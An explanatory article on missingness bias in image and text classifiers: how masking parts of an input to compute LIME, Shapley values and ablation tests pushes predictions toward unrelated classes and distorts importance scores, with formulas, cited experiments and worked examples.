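# Missingness bias: how classifiers respond to removed inputs, and how models are trained to handle them

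## What it means to remove part of an input

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell the reason for a prediction just by reading them. Feature attribution methods partly explain a prediction by scoring how important each part of the input was to it. A part may be a pixel, a square patch of an image, a word in a sentence or a patient's age in a medical record.

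Many of these methods work by removing part of the input. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. To find out how much the owner contributed to the prediction, we can remove the owner from the image and run the classifier again. If the probability of the predicted class barely changes, the owner mattered little. The same procedure works for the dog's snout or any other patch.

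Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 published methods that rest on this principle. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes parts of the input, which model output it examines, and how it summarizes many comparisons as scores. Every number the method computes depends on the first choice.

### Notation

An input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ has $d$ parts. For example, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, has 14 × 14 = 196 patches, so $d = 196$. Let $D$ be the set of all parts and $S$ the set of parts to keep. The masked input keeps $x_S$, the values of the parts in $S$, and takes the values of all other parts from a reference input $r$, such as an all-black picture.

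The model is $f$, and $f_c(x)$ is the probability that it gives to class $c$. Its output on the masked input is $f_c(x_S, r)$. The removal rate is the share of parts outside $S$: with 49 of 196 patches black, it is 25%. The quantity of interest is usually the fall in the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_S, r)$$

The ideal replacement for $f(x_S, r)$ is a function $F(x_S)$ that takes only the kept parts. Covert and colleagues require that its output not depend on the values of the removed parts, and that it equal $f(x)$ when nothing is missing. Many functions meet both requirements. For example, the reference picture can be black, grey or bright green, and the three can give different answers for the same photograph and the same $S$.

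### Why a trained network has no setting for "absent"

A standard classifier expects a number in every position of its input. In a colour photograph, each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, and no combination of them means that the pixel is missing. Zero in all three is black. Many vision systems first subtract the average colour of the training images, so zero then represents that average, which is close to grey.

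Setting an input value to zero removes it from a linear model, because the model adds up terms of the form weight times value, and a zero deletes one term without changing the others. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and adds that deep networks lack this property. Their layers combine the parts of an input nonlinearly, and a black patch is combined with the rest like any other patch. Black can also be evidence itself, as in a picture of a black camera.

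How a mask affects a network's computation depends on the architecture. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and writes the sum of the products into a new grid, which the next layer processes with its own filters. This arithmetic needs a value at every pixel, so pixels cannot simply be left out. Covering part of the picture with a black square creates four sharp borders that were not in the original, and filters that detect edges produce large values along them.

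A vision transformer first cuts the picture into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. Layers of self-attention then update each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, using weights computed anew for each picture. Self-attention accepts any number of tokens, so the model can in principle leave out a patch. But when part of a photograph is blacked out, a vision transformer ordinarily turns the black patches into tokens too and mixes them with the rest.

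People therefore imitate removal, usually by replacing an image region with black, the mean colour, a random colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the region, values from other images, or new content that a generative model paints in to suit the surroundings (inpainting). In text, they can delete the word, set its numerical representation to zero, or replace it with a special MASK token. Here, "masking" refers to the simplest and most common group of methods, which overwrite the part with a fixed value such as black, the mean colour, or a MASK token.

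Each alternative has drawbacks. Blurring fails the requirement that the output ignore the removed values, because a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain. Inpainting avoids the black square, and Mucsányi and colleagues consider it the most promising option, but the explanation then depends on what a second model tends to generate.

### How attribution methods use masked predictions

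LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels, and describes each altered copy of the picture by a string $z'$ of ones and zeros: one for a superpixel left as it was, zero for a superpixel turned grey. LIME picks at random how many superpixels to keep and then which ones, builds the corresponding picture $z$, and records the model's output $f(z)$. After many such draws it fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the recorded outputs by minimising

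$$\sum \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result short enough to read. The weight $w_i$ is the score of superpixel $i$. It comes out positive when, other superpixels being equal, copies that show superpixel $i$ tend to get a higher probability than copies that hide it. Implementations differ in detail: Jain and colleagues use 1,000 altered copies per image and fit the linear model to the raw class score from which the network computes the probability.

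Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the parts of the input and the payoff is the model's output. The contribution of patch $i$ depends on what else is visible, since a dog's left ear adds little once the rest of the head is in view and may add a lot when it is not. The Shapley value therefore averages the contribution of patch $i$ over all sets $S$ of other patches:

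$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[f_c(x_{S \cup \{i\}}, r) - f_c(x_S, r)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability of getting $S$ by drawing a size uniformly from 0 to $d-1$, then drawing a set of that size at random. With 196 patches there are about $10^{59}$ possible sets, so SHAP, the best-known method built on Shapley values, relies on sampling or other approximations. The scores of all parts add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(r)$, the difference between the output on the full picture and the output on the reference picture alone. Shapley values are the only scores that have both this additive property and strong monotonicity (if a part makes at least as large a difference in one model as in another, whatever else is visible, its score must be at least as large). Mucsányi and colleagues accept this theorem but see no compelling reason to require either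 property.

Both procedures draw the number of visible parts uniformly, so the average query hides roughly half the picture. LIME reduces the effect somewhat by giving heavily altered copies less weight, but the scores are still based almost entirely on outputs for pictures with large pieces overwritten.

### Testing an explanation by removal

There is generally no ground truth for which patches drove a prediction, so researchers also test explanations by removing parts of the input. In the top-k ablation test, they remove the $k$ parts that an explanation ranks highest and check how often the model's predicted class changes. If the ranking is good, the prediction should change after only a few removals, and sooner than if parts were removed in random order.

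Two related measures track the model's confidence instead of its final choice. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed them for text classifiers, where an explanation is a set of words or sentences that supposedly support the prediction. Let $E$ be the set of parts that the explanation marks as important. In the notation above,

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_E, r)$$

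$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_{D \setminus E}, r)$$

Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when only the marked parts remain. Lower is better, since a small drop means that those parts were nearly enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the marked parts go and everything else stays, and there higher is better. (The names invite confusion, because a high "sufficiency" score is a bad one.)

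Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on how many parts of the input the explanation may mark. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages sufficiency over inputs that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and comprehensiveness over inputs that keep 95%, 90%, 80% and 50%.

Suppose a classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.90 for the photograph of the dog and its owner. An explanation marks 20 of the 196 patches, all on the dog's head.

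| Input | Probability of "beagle" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.90 | – |
| Only the 20 marked patches, the rest black | 0.75 | sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| The 20 marked patches black, the rest intact | 0.30 | comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

If "teddy bear" gets 0.45 in the last case, the predicted class has changed, and the image counts as a flip in the top-k ablation test with $k = 20$. The explanation looks good by every measure on these figures, but the sufficiency score is computed from an image that is about 90% black.

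### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Some of the drop of 0.60 may come from the strangeness of the partly blackened picture, so the drop alone does not show that the dog's head carried most of the evidence for "beagle". The classifier's training images were whole photographs, presumably with few if any black squares pasted over them. A partly blackened picture is an out-of-distribution input, a kind of input the model did not meet in training, and training did little to determine the model's output for it.

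Suppose blacking out 20 patches of blank wall behind the owner lowers the probability of "beagle" from 0.90 to 0.55. The wall probably isn't strong evidence for a beagle, but it could be, since classifiers do pick up on backgrounds that happen to go with a class. Subtracting 0.35 from the result for the head isn't a reliable way to correct for the mask, because a mask's effect may vary with its shape and position. A mask can even raise the probability of the predicted class.

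Hase and colleagues credit Sara Hooker and her co-authors with the most concrete statement of this confound, which is that when performance falls on such inputs, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the removal of information or the shift away from the training distribution. Hase and colleagues also think the argument needs strengthening. They point out that, for one fixed, trained model, replacing part of the input unambiguously caused the fall. Asking what the model would have predicted if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training.

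That objection has force, though there is a benchmark that involves only the original model. Covert and colleagues argue that the one way of removing parts that agrees with the rules of probability is to average the model's output over all the complete inputs that share the kept parts, each weighted by how likely it is given those parts. In symbols this is $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. For the dog without its head, it means running the classifier on every plausible photograph with the same body, arms and room, and taking the weighted mean. Every picture in that average is a realistic one. The fall in confidence then splits in two:

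$$f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x_S, r) = \underbrace{f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \mathbb{E}[f_{\hat{y}}(X) \mid x_S]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f_{\hat{y}}(X) \mid x_S] - f_{\hat{y}}(x_S, r)}_{\text{effect of the stand-in}}$$

If the average in the example were 0.50, then 0.40 of the drop would come from losing the information in the head and 0.20 would come from the black squares. Jain and colleagues named this second kind of systematic distortion missingness bias. Nobody can compute the average exactly for photographs, because that requires knowing the true distribution of the missing patches given the visible ones. A single masked prediction gives only the total drop of 0.60.

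## How classifiers behave when parts of an image are masked

Comparing networks over many images can roughly separate the effect of lost information from the effect of the mask itself. The simplest comparison masks the same share of every image and varies only whether the network was trained on images masked this way.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, compared classifiers trained on ordinary photographs with classifiers trained on masked ones. They used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 50 layers, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked each photograph by replacing a random 90% of its pixels with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, but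 only 0.5% of the masked ones. Random guessing would get 0.1%. New copies of the network trained from scratch on masked photographs classified 63.53% of the masked test photographs correctly, on average over five runs.

The remaining tenth of the pixels is therefore enough for 63.53% accuracy. The ordinary network lost about 76 percentage points, and missing information can account for only about 13 of them. The other 63 come from the network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

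This split is approximate because it comes from comparing two models. If the original model's probabilities are accurate, the split comes close to separating the effect of lost information on that model from the effect of the stand-in for the masked pixels. In that case, averaging the model's probabilities over all plausible completions of a masked picture gives the probability of each class given the visible pixels, which is also what the new network learns to estimate.

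Hooker and colleagues repeated the training at several removal rates and on two smaller collections, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). The table gives the accuracy of networks trained and tested at the same removal rate.

| Pixels removed at random | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| 10% | 72.65% | 60.11% | 80.66% |
| 30% | 71.02% | 55.65% | 78.30% |
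| 50% | 69.13% | 51.10% | 75.80% |
| 70% | 67.06% | 46.45% | 72.98% |
| 90% | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |

Losing information matters much more for the birds, probably because telling similar species apart takes fine detail. But removing scattered pixels is fairly mild. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so one pixel in ten still gives a coarse version of the whole picture. Attribution methods for images more often hide whole patches or superpixels, which can cover all of a dog's head.

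### Drift toward mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues took every fifth image in ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in all, and blacked out more and more of the 196 patches in each. They did this in three orders: random, most salient first, and least salient first. A patch's salience was its mean value on a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the output of a standard ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 they tested was trained only on randomly cropped and mirrored photographs, with nothing that resembled a mask.

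In one example, the network classified a picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle" when random patches were blacked out. When patches were removed in order of salience, starting with either the most or the least salient, the label was "jigsaw puzzle" in one case and "cliff dwelling" in the other. A photograph covered in a grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so "crossword puzzle" is a reasonable description of the mask.

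The same thing happened across the whole set. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so a good classifier's predictions should spread evenly over them. After Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each picture, the predictions piled up on a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They summarised the spread by its entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of images for which the network predicts class $c$, the class entropy is

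$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy of the predicted classes is highest when all classes are predicted equally often, at $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ for ImageNet, and it is zero when every prediction is the same. If half of all predictions were "maze" and the rest were spread evenly over the other 999 classes, it would be about 4.1. In the experiment, the entropy fell steeply as patches were removed, regardless of the order of removal. Mistakes spread evenly over the classes would have kept it high, so the fall shows that masking made the classifier more likely to give different photographs the same wrong labels.

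Jain and colleagues also counted how often the predicted class changed from the one for the full picture. Removing the least salient patches first is the most informative order, because it should remove mostly background at the start. Predictions still changed quickly, which suggests that lost evidence was not the main cause. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that salience is only a rough guide to relevance, so some of these patches may have mattered. When they left the patches out of the computation of a vision transformer of similar size, it kept most of its predictions on the same pictures.

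A changed prediction can still be sensible. With the dog's head hidden, "basset" instead of "beagle" would be a fair guess from the body. To allow for this, Jain and colleagues measured how close each changed prediction was to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of kinds, where two breeds of dog are much closer together than a dog and a maze. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the old ones.

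### The pattern and colour of the mask

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They divided each ImageNet picture into roughly 200 parts, using either square patches or superpixels computed by the SLIC or Quickshift algorithm, and hid the parts in the same three orders. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 under black masks, averaged over removal rates from 0% to 100%.

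| Parts blacked out | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 squares | 18.1% | 34.0% | 58.2% |
| SLIC superpixels | 34.7% | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| Quickshift superpixels | 39.5% | 12.4% | 76.7% |

Removing the most salient superpixels first does the most damage, as expected. With squares the order reverses, and random removal does more damage than removing the most salient squares first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the pattern of the mask. Random squares are scattered over the picture like a maze or a crossword, whereas the most salient squares tend to form one connected block. Lost information cannot easily explain the reversal, since random removal should leave more of the useful evidence visible. The reversal also appears with black squares in the six other convolutional architectures they tested, which range from AlexNet, a small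 early network, to EfficientNet.

Average accuracy over all removal rates cannot be close to 100%, because no classifier can recognise a picture that is entirely hidden. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore use layer masking as a reference point. This technique keeps the trained ResNet-50's weights but confines the computation to the visible region. With random squares removed, layer masking raised average accuracy from 18.1% to 57.7% and average class entropy from 2.57 to 5.65. If the entropies use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 13 and 285 equally frequent classes. The weights and the visible pixels are the same in both conditions, so this result avoids one weakness of the comparison by Hooker and colleagues, in which the two networks have different weights.

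The colour of the mask matters too. Grey squares in random order gave the ordinary ResNet-50 an average accuracy of 24.0%, against 18.1% for black ones. The gap was far larger for two networks, MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet, whose training had included pictures with grey areas as a form of data augmentation, meaning random alterations that make a network more robust:

| Network | Random grey squares | Random black squares |
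|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 24.0% | 18.1% |
| ResNet-50, training with grey areas | 72.3% | 65.1% |
| MobileNet-v3, training with grey areas | 62.1% | 27.2% |
| EfficientNet, training with grey areas | 66.1% | 25.2% |

A grey square hides as much of the image as a black one, so the difference of 35 to 41 points for MobileNet-v3 and EfficientNet can only come from how the networks respond to the colour. The ResNet-50 trained with grey areas also did well on black squares, so training with one colour sometimes helps a network handle another, though evidently not always.

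These figures also limit how far the results of Jain and colleagues generalise, because they deliberately trained their ResNet-50 with a plain procedure. The predictions of a convolutional network trained with stronger augmentation may drift much less toward mazes, so anyone who wants to explain such a network would need to measure it separately.

The outline of a mask can also distort predictions. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses exactly along their contour leaves a black shape that looks like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by masking the main object in each picture along its contour. For comparison, they cut the same mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which hides the same amount of the picture without showing the object's outline. They compared black and grey masks with layer masking in both conditions.

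The direction of the bias depends on which classes resemble the mask. When sunglasses or obelisks were masked, accuracy fell much less with black or grey masks than with layer masking, because the network was responding to the shape of the hole. Its predictions would wrongly suggest that it recognises sunglasses largely from the face and the background. In other cases, the mask supplied false evidence for another class and made the rest of the picture seem less useful than it was. The network often classified a blacked-out prairie grouse as a "black grouse", a related bird whose colour matches the mask, and it classified a blacked-out bee-eater as a kite or a vulture.

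### Other networks, fills and datasets

Jain and colleagues checked whether their results depended on ResNet-50 or on black squares. They repeated the experiments with the smaller ResNet-18, with two convolutional networks of different design (VGG-16 and Inception v3), and with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The findings were much the same. The last network's robustness to small changes did not protect it against large black areas.

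Their networks' results with black masks closely matched those with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per picture, or a random colour for every pixel. The bias appeared at every patch size tested, from 14 × 14 to 56 × 56 pixels, but was weaker for very large patches. That fits the explanation based on the mask's pattern, since a few large blocks look less like a crossword than many small ones. Removing 50 superpixels from pictures divided into more than 130 also strongly disturbed the ResNet-50's predictions. Predictions again changed quickly as random patches were blacked out in pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels for the test.

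Blurring the hidden region produced less bias than filling it with any fixed colour. But even the strong blur that Jain and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, left some of the region recognisable, so part of the improvement may come from removing less of the content.

Inpainting has a similar weakness. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because masks and blurs tend to produce unrealistic pictures unlike anything in the training data. But Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a generative model filling in a dog's missing snout may well paint another snout, since that is the most likely content. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) addresses this problem in a photograph of three rose hips by widening the mask slightly beyond the superpixel's edge, which hides artifacts there and pushes the generative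 model to continue the background. The classifier's confidence then dropped significantly. The apparent importance of the rose hips therefore depends on how wide the mask is, even when the filled-in picture looks natural.

Another experiment by Jain and colleagues is closer to how people use masking to debug models. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to list every kind of object in pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with boxes around objects of 80 kinds. They then removed the area inside each "person" box in 21,634 images that contain people, except where it overlapped another object's box. They blacked out this area for the ResNet-50 and deleted the patches covering it for the transformer.

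The change in the list of other objects was measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of objects on the lists both before and after masking divided by the number on at least one of them. For example, if the list goes from "dog, frisbee, bench" to "dog, bench, laptop", two objects are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the similarity is 0.5. The ResNet-50's lists changed more than the transformer's.

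Some change in the predictions is legitimate because a person in mid-swing is evidence for a tennis racket, and a good classifier should become less sure of the racket once the person is removed. The experiment doesn't measure how much change would be right, so its evidence comes from the gap between the two networks. Missingness bias is a likely cause of that gap, but the ResNet-50 may also rely more on people as clues to other objects.

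More recent evidence of this kind is limited. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) includes a qualitative check, showing partly masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies but that vision transformers still classify correctly when the hidden patches are deleted.

### A missed tumor

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) adapted a vision transformer to brain scans and blacked out some of the patches. The model correctly predicted "tumor" on one full scan, and still did when they kept only some of the relevant patches. But when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumor visible, the prediction changed to "healthy".

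Masking more of the scans shifted predictions toward "healthy", even when the central patches, where a tumor is most likely to be, were left unmasked. The example shows that a vision transformer is not enough to prevent the bias if black patches still enter the computation.

Sridhar and colleagues do not establish why the shift goes toward "healthy". The model may have learned to associate black areas with the absence of disease, because scans normally contain black areas outside the head. This error is harder to spot than the ones on ImageNet, where "maze" is obviously the wrong answer for a flatworm. Because "healthy" is a believable answer for a brain scan, someone studying the model could easily conclude that the blacked-out patches had contained the evidence for the tumor.

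Missingness bias might differ between medical scans and ImageNet photographs, because the scans vary less. Sridhar and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data or on the model's architecture.

### A single number for the shift

To compare models and remedies, Sridhar and colleagues reduce the shift in predictions to one number. Let $p_c$ be the share of ordinary inputs for which the model predicts class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked inputs for which it does so. The masked inputs come from removing each part independently with a fixed probability. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the masked frequencies from the clean ones:

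$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

It is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose a model predicts "tumor" for half of a set of ordinary scans and "healthy" for the other half. On masked scans it predicts "healthy" 90% of the time. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

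If every masked scan came out as "healthy", the value would be $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for a model whose predictions on clean scans are evenly split. The order of the two distributions matters, and swapping the clean and masked frequencies in the same example gives 0.51. The measure becomes infinite if the model predicts some class on masked inputs that it never predicts on clean ones, which can easily happen with 1,000 classes and a small sample.

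The class entropy from the ImageNet experiments is closely related to this divergence. When a model's predictions on clean inputs are spread evenly over $C$ classes, the formula simplifies to $D_{\text{KL}} = \ln C - H(q)$, where $H(q)$ is the class entropy on masked inputs. The divergence then rises by as much as the entropy falls.

Both measures depend only on how many predictions fall in each class, so they can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy", and masking flips every prediction. The totals are still 50 and 50, so the KL divergence is zero. A complete swap is unlikely in practice, but if 20 predictions change in each direction, 40% of the predictions are different and the KL divergence is still zero. With many classes, changes between equally common classes can cancel out in the same way.

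The measure can also indicate a bias where there is none. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and a model classifies every scan correctly. If each scan is then completely hidden, the best the model can do is give "healthy" a probability of 0.6 every time, so it always predicts "healthy". The class frequencies go from 60/40 to 100/0, and the KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, more than in the first example, even though the model has responded correctly to losing all its information. The same effect occurs to a lesser degree whenever partial masks remove real evidence and the model falls back on the more common class.

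This false alarm arises because the measure counts only the top class for each input and discards the probabilities. Averaging the probabilities avoids it. Under the benchmark of averaging the model's output over all plausible completions, the mean probability of each class over many inputs must be the same before and after masking, as long as the choice of parts to remove does not depend on the input:

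$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[f_c(X) \mid X_S]\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[f_c(X)]$$

In the example, the mean probability of "healthy" is 0.6 on both clean and hidden scans, so the divergence between the averages is zero, as it should be. Any shift in these averages beyond sampling error is a departure from the benchmark. The swap would still not show up in the averages, because the changes in the two directions cancel out there too. Counting changed predictions image by image detects the swap, but that count also rises when a mask hides real evidence.

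## How the bias enters importance scores

LIME and Shapley values combine hundreds or thousands of masked predictions into one score per patch, so errors in those predictions can grow, shrink or cancel out. Sridhar and colleagues argue that if a model's predictions on masked inputs are wrong, the resulting scores are not a reliable guide to its reasoning. Some distortions change the size of every score without changing the ranking, while others rank irrelevant patches above relevant ones.

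### What a mask does to a score

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, describe LIME and Shapley values as linear summaries of the masked outputs. Let the list $v$ hold the model's output for each of the $2^d$ possible sets of visible patches. The scores are then

$$\phi = A v$$

where $A$ is a table of weights that does not depend on the outputs. (For LIME, this is true once the method has drawn its altered copies, provided no cap limits the number of non-zero weights.) We can split each output into two parts:

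$$f_c(x_S, r) = t(S) + b(S)$$

Here $t(S)$ is the true part, the average over all plausible completions. The artefact $b(S)$ is the error that the mask adds, and it is zero when nothing is hidden. Because the summary is linear, the scores also split, into $At + Ab$. The error in the scores, $Ab$, is what the method would return if the artefact were the model's entire output.

Suppose first that the artefact depends only on the number $m$ of hidden patches, and write it as $b(m)$. When $s$ other patches are visible, revealing patch $i$ lowers the number of hidden patches from $d-s$ to $d-s-1$. The Shapley value gives every $s$ from 0 to $d-1$ the same total weight, so the artefact adds

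$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\bigl[b(d-s-1) - b(d-s)\bigr] = \frac{b(0)-b(d)}{d}$$

Each intermediate value of $b$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and only the first and last remain. The result does not depend on $i$, so every patch's score shifts by the same amount and the ranking does not change.

LIME behaves similarly if the artefact is linear, $b(m) = \beta m$. Each visible patch then reduces the artefact by $\beta$, so a least-squares fit with a constant term and no penalty on large weights shifts every weight by exactly $-\beta$. If the artefact is curved, the shift is the same for every patch only on average over many draws, and the part of the artefact that a linear model cannot fit adds noise to each weight.

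In this example, a picture has four patches with true weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0. The true part is 0.30 when every patch is hidden, and each visible patch adds its weight, so it is 0.80 for the full picture. The table gives the Shapley values under four invented artefacts.

| Patch | True weight | Output falls 0.07 per hidden patch | Output rises 0.07 per hidden patch | Output falls 0.24 when patches 3 and 4 are both hidden | Output is 0 once two patches are hidden |
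|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The first two artefacts depend only on the number of hidden patches, so they preserve the ranking of the patches but can distort the sizes and signs of their scores. Two irrelevant patches look like weak evidence for the class when the mask lowers the output, and like evidence against it when the mask raises the output, as black patches did for "healthy" on the brain scans. In the second case, ranking patches by absolute score would put both of them ahead of patch 2.

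In the third case, patches 3 and 4 are side by side, and hiding both produces a black rectangle that resembles some other object. Each gets half of the 0.24, which is enough to raise its score above patch 2's. Hiding one patch at a time would not reveal the problem, since the rectangle appears only when both are black.

The last column is perhaps closest to a ResNet-50 that classifies almost any heavily masked image as a maze. Once the output has collapsed, it no longer depends on which patches are visible. The patches are still ranked correctly in this column, but patch 2 leads the irrelevant patches by only 0.03 instead of 0.10. If an image has 196 patches and a typical query hides about half of them, most queries could fall in the collapsed range. The remaining differences between patches may then be smaller than the sampling error.

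Real masks produce artefacts that depend on which parts they cover, as with the scattered squares and the sunglasses-shaped hole. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes how filling the covered parts with black or the mean colour adds information to a picture, such as new black dots.

Text has the same problem, even when real words replace the hidden ones. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the example of the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned BERT classified as negative. BERT is a language model trained on large amounts of text to predict words hidden behind MASK tokens. The paper's reference ranking, from most to least support for "negative", is "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". When randomly sampled values replaced the hidden words, the ranks of "plot" and "but" were misleading in most cases,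 and more samples did not fix this. Some replacements lower the probability of "negative" so much that a word supporting that label appears to count against it when revealed.

Decker and colleagues also try to bound the damage for a single explanation. Their bound uses calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a class a probability of 70%, 70% belong to that class. Let $\phi^*$ be the scores that a model calibrated on every kind of masked input would produce, and let $CE_{\max}$ be the largest calibration error over all sets of visible parts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

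$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \le 2\,CE_{\max} + \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$$

This is too loose to be useful in practice. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left-hand side can never exceed 4, however badly calibrated the model is. (The paper also breaks down a group of features' predictive power, averaged over a dataset, into terms that include the calibration error.)

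In their experiment, they rescaled the outputs of ImageNet classifiers by an amount that depended on the removal rate, then measured how much explanations changed when the input changed very slightly. With black masks on a ResNet-50, the correction reduced this average sensitivity by 12% for LIME and by 5% for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model. For a vision transformer, LIME's sensitivity fell by 23%. Distorted outputs therefore account for some of the instability, but most of it remained after the correction.

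### LIME with eight mask colours

If masks were neutral, their colour would not affect importance scores. Jain and colleagues tested this on LIME with the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. These are black, white and six saturated colours such as magenta. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they computed one LIME explanation per colour from 1,000 altered copies. They then took the $k$ highest-scoring patches under each colour and measured the overlap for all 28 pairs of colours by Jaccard similarity.

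For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the rankings agreed only slightly more than random ones would. Chance agreement rises with $k$. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two, a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.05. At $k = 100$, the similarity is about 0.34 because each set covers about half the image.

The disagreement between colours suggests that the artefacts depend on which patches are hidden, or that the signal is so compressed that noise determines the order. If the artefacts depended only on the number of hidden patches, they would have shifted the scores without reordering them, and the colours would have agreed. Jain and colleagues did not run LIME twice with the same colour, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is sampling noise. That noise may be considerable, because LIME estimates 196 weights from 1,000 copies.

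A more charitable reading is that changing the reference picture changes the question being answered, because Shapley values are relative to that reference. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a comparison of masking choices for detecting floods in satellite radar images, cites a proposal by Mamalakis and colleagues to choose the reference to fit the purpose of the explanation. That makes sense in geoscience, where a reference can represent a meaningful physical state, but it is less convincing for ImageNet. Someone who asks which patches made the network predict "beagle" has no reason to care about the contrast with magenta squares, and probably expects one answer, not a different one for each reference.

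If there is one correct ranking, most of these eight rankings must be far from it, because they are far from each other. But even if they had agreed, they could all have been wrong, because all eight colours could share an artefact, for example from the sharp borders of the squares.

### Bad explanations and bad tests

Jain and colleagues next applied the top-k ablation test to four rankings of the patches in each picture. The first was the LIME explanation of the model under test. The second was the LIME explanation of a model with the same architecture but trained with a different random seed. The third came from the other architecture, so the ResNet-50 was tested with the explanation of a small vision transformer. The fourth was random.

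Removing the top patches changed the ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four lists, so the model's own explanation did no better than a random list. With superpixels instead of patches, the explanations were still harder to tell apart on the ResNet than on the transformer, and hiding random superpixels again changed predictions quickly.

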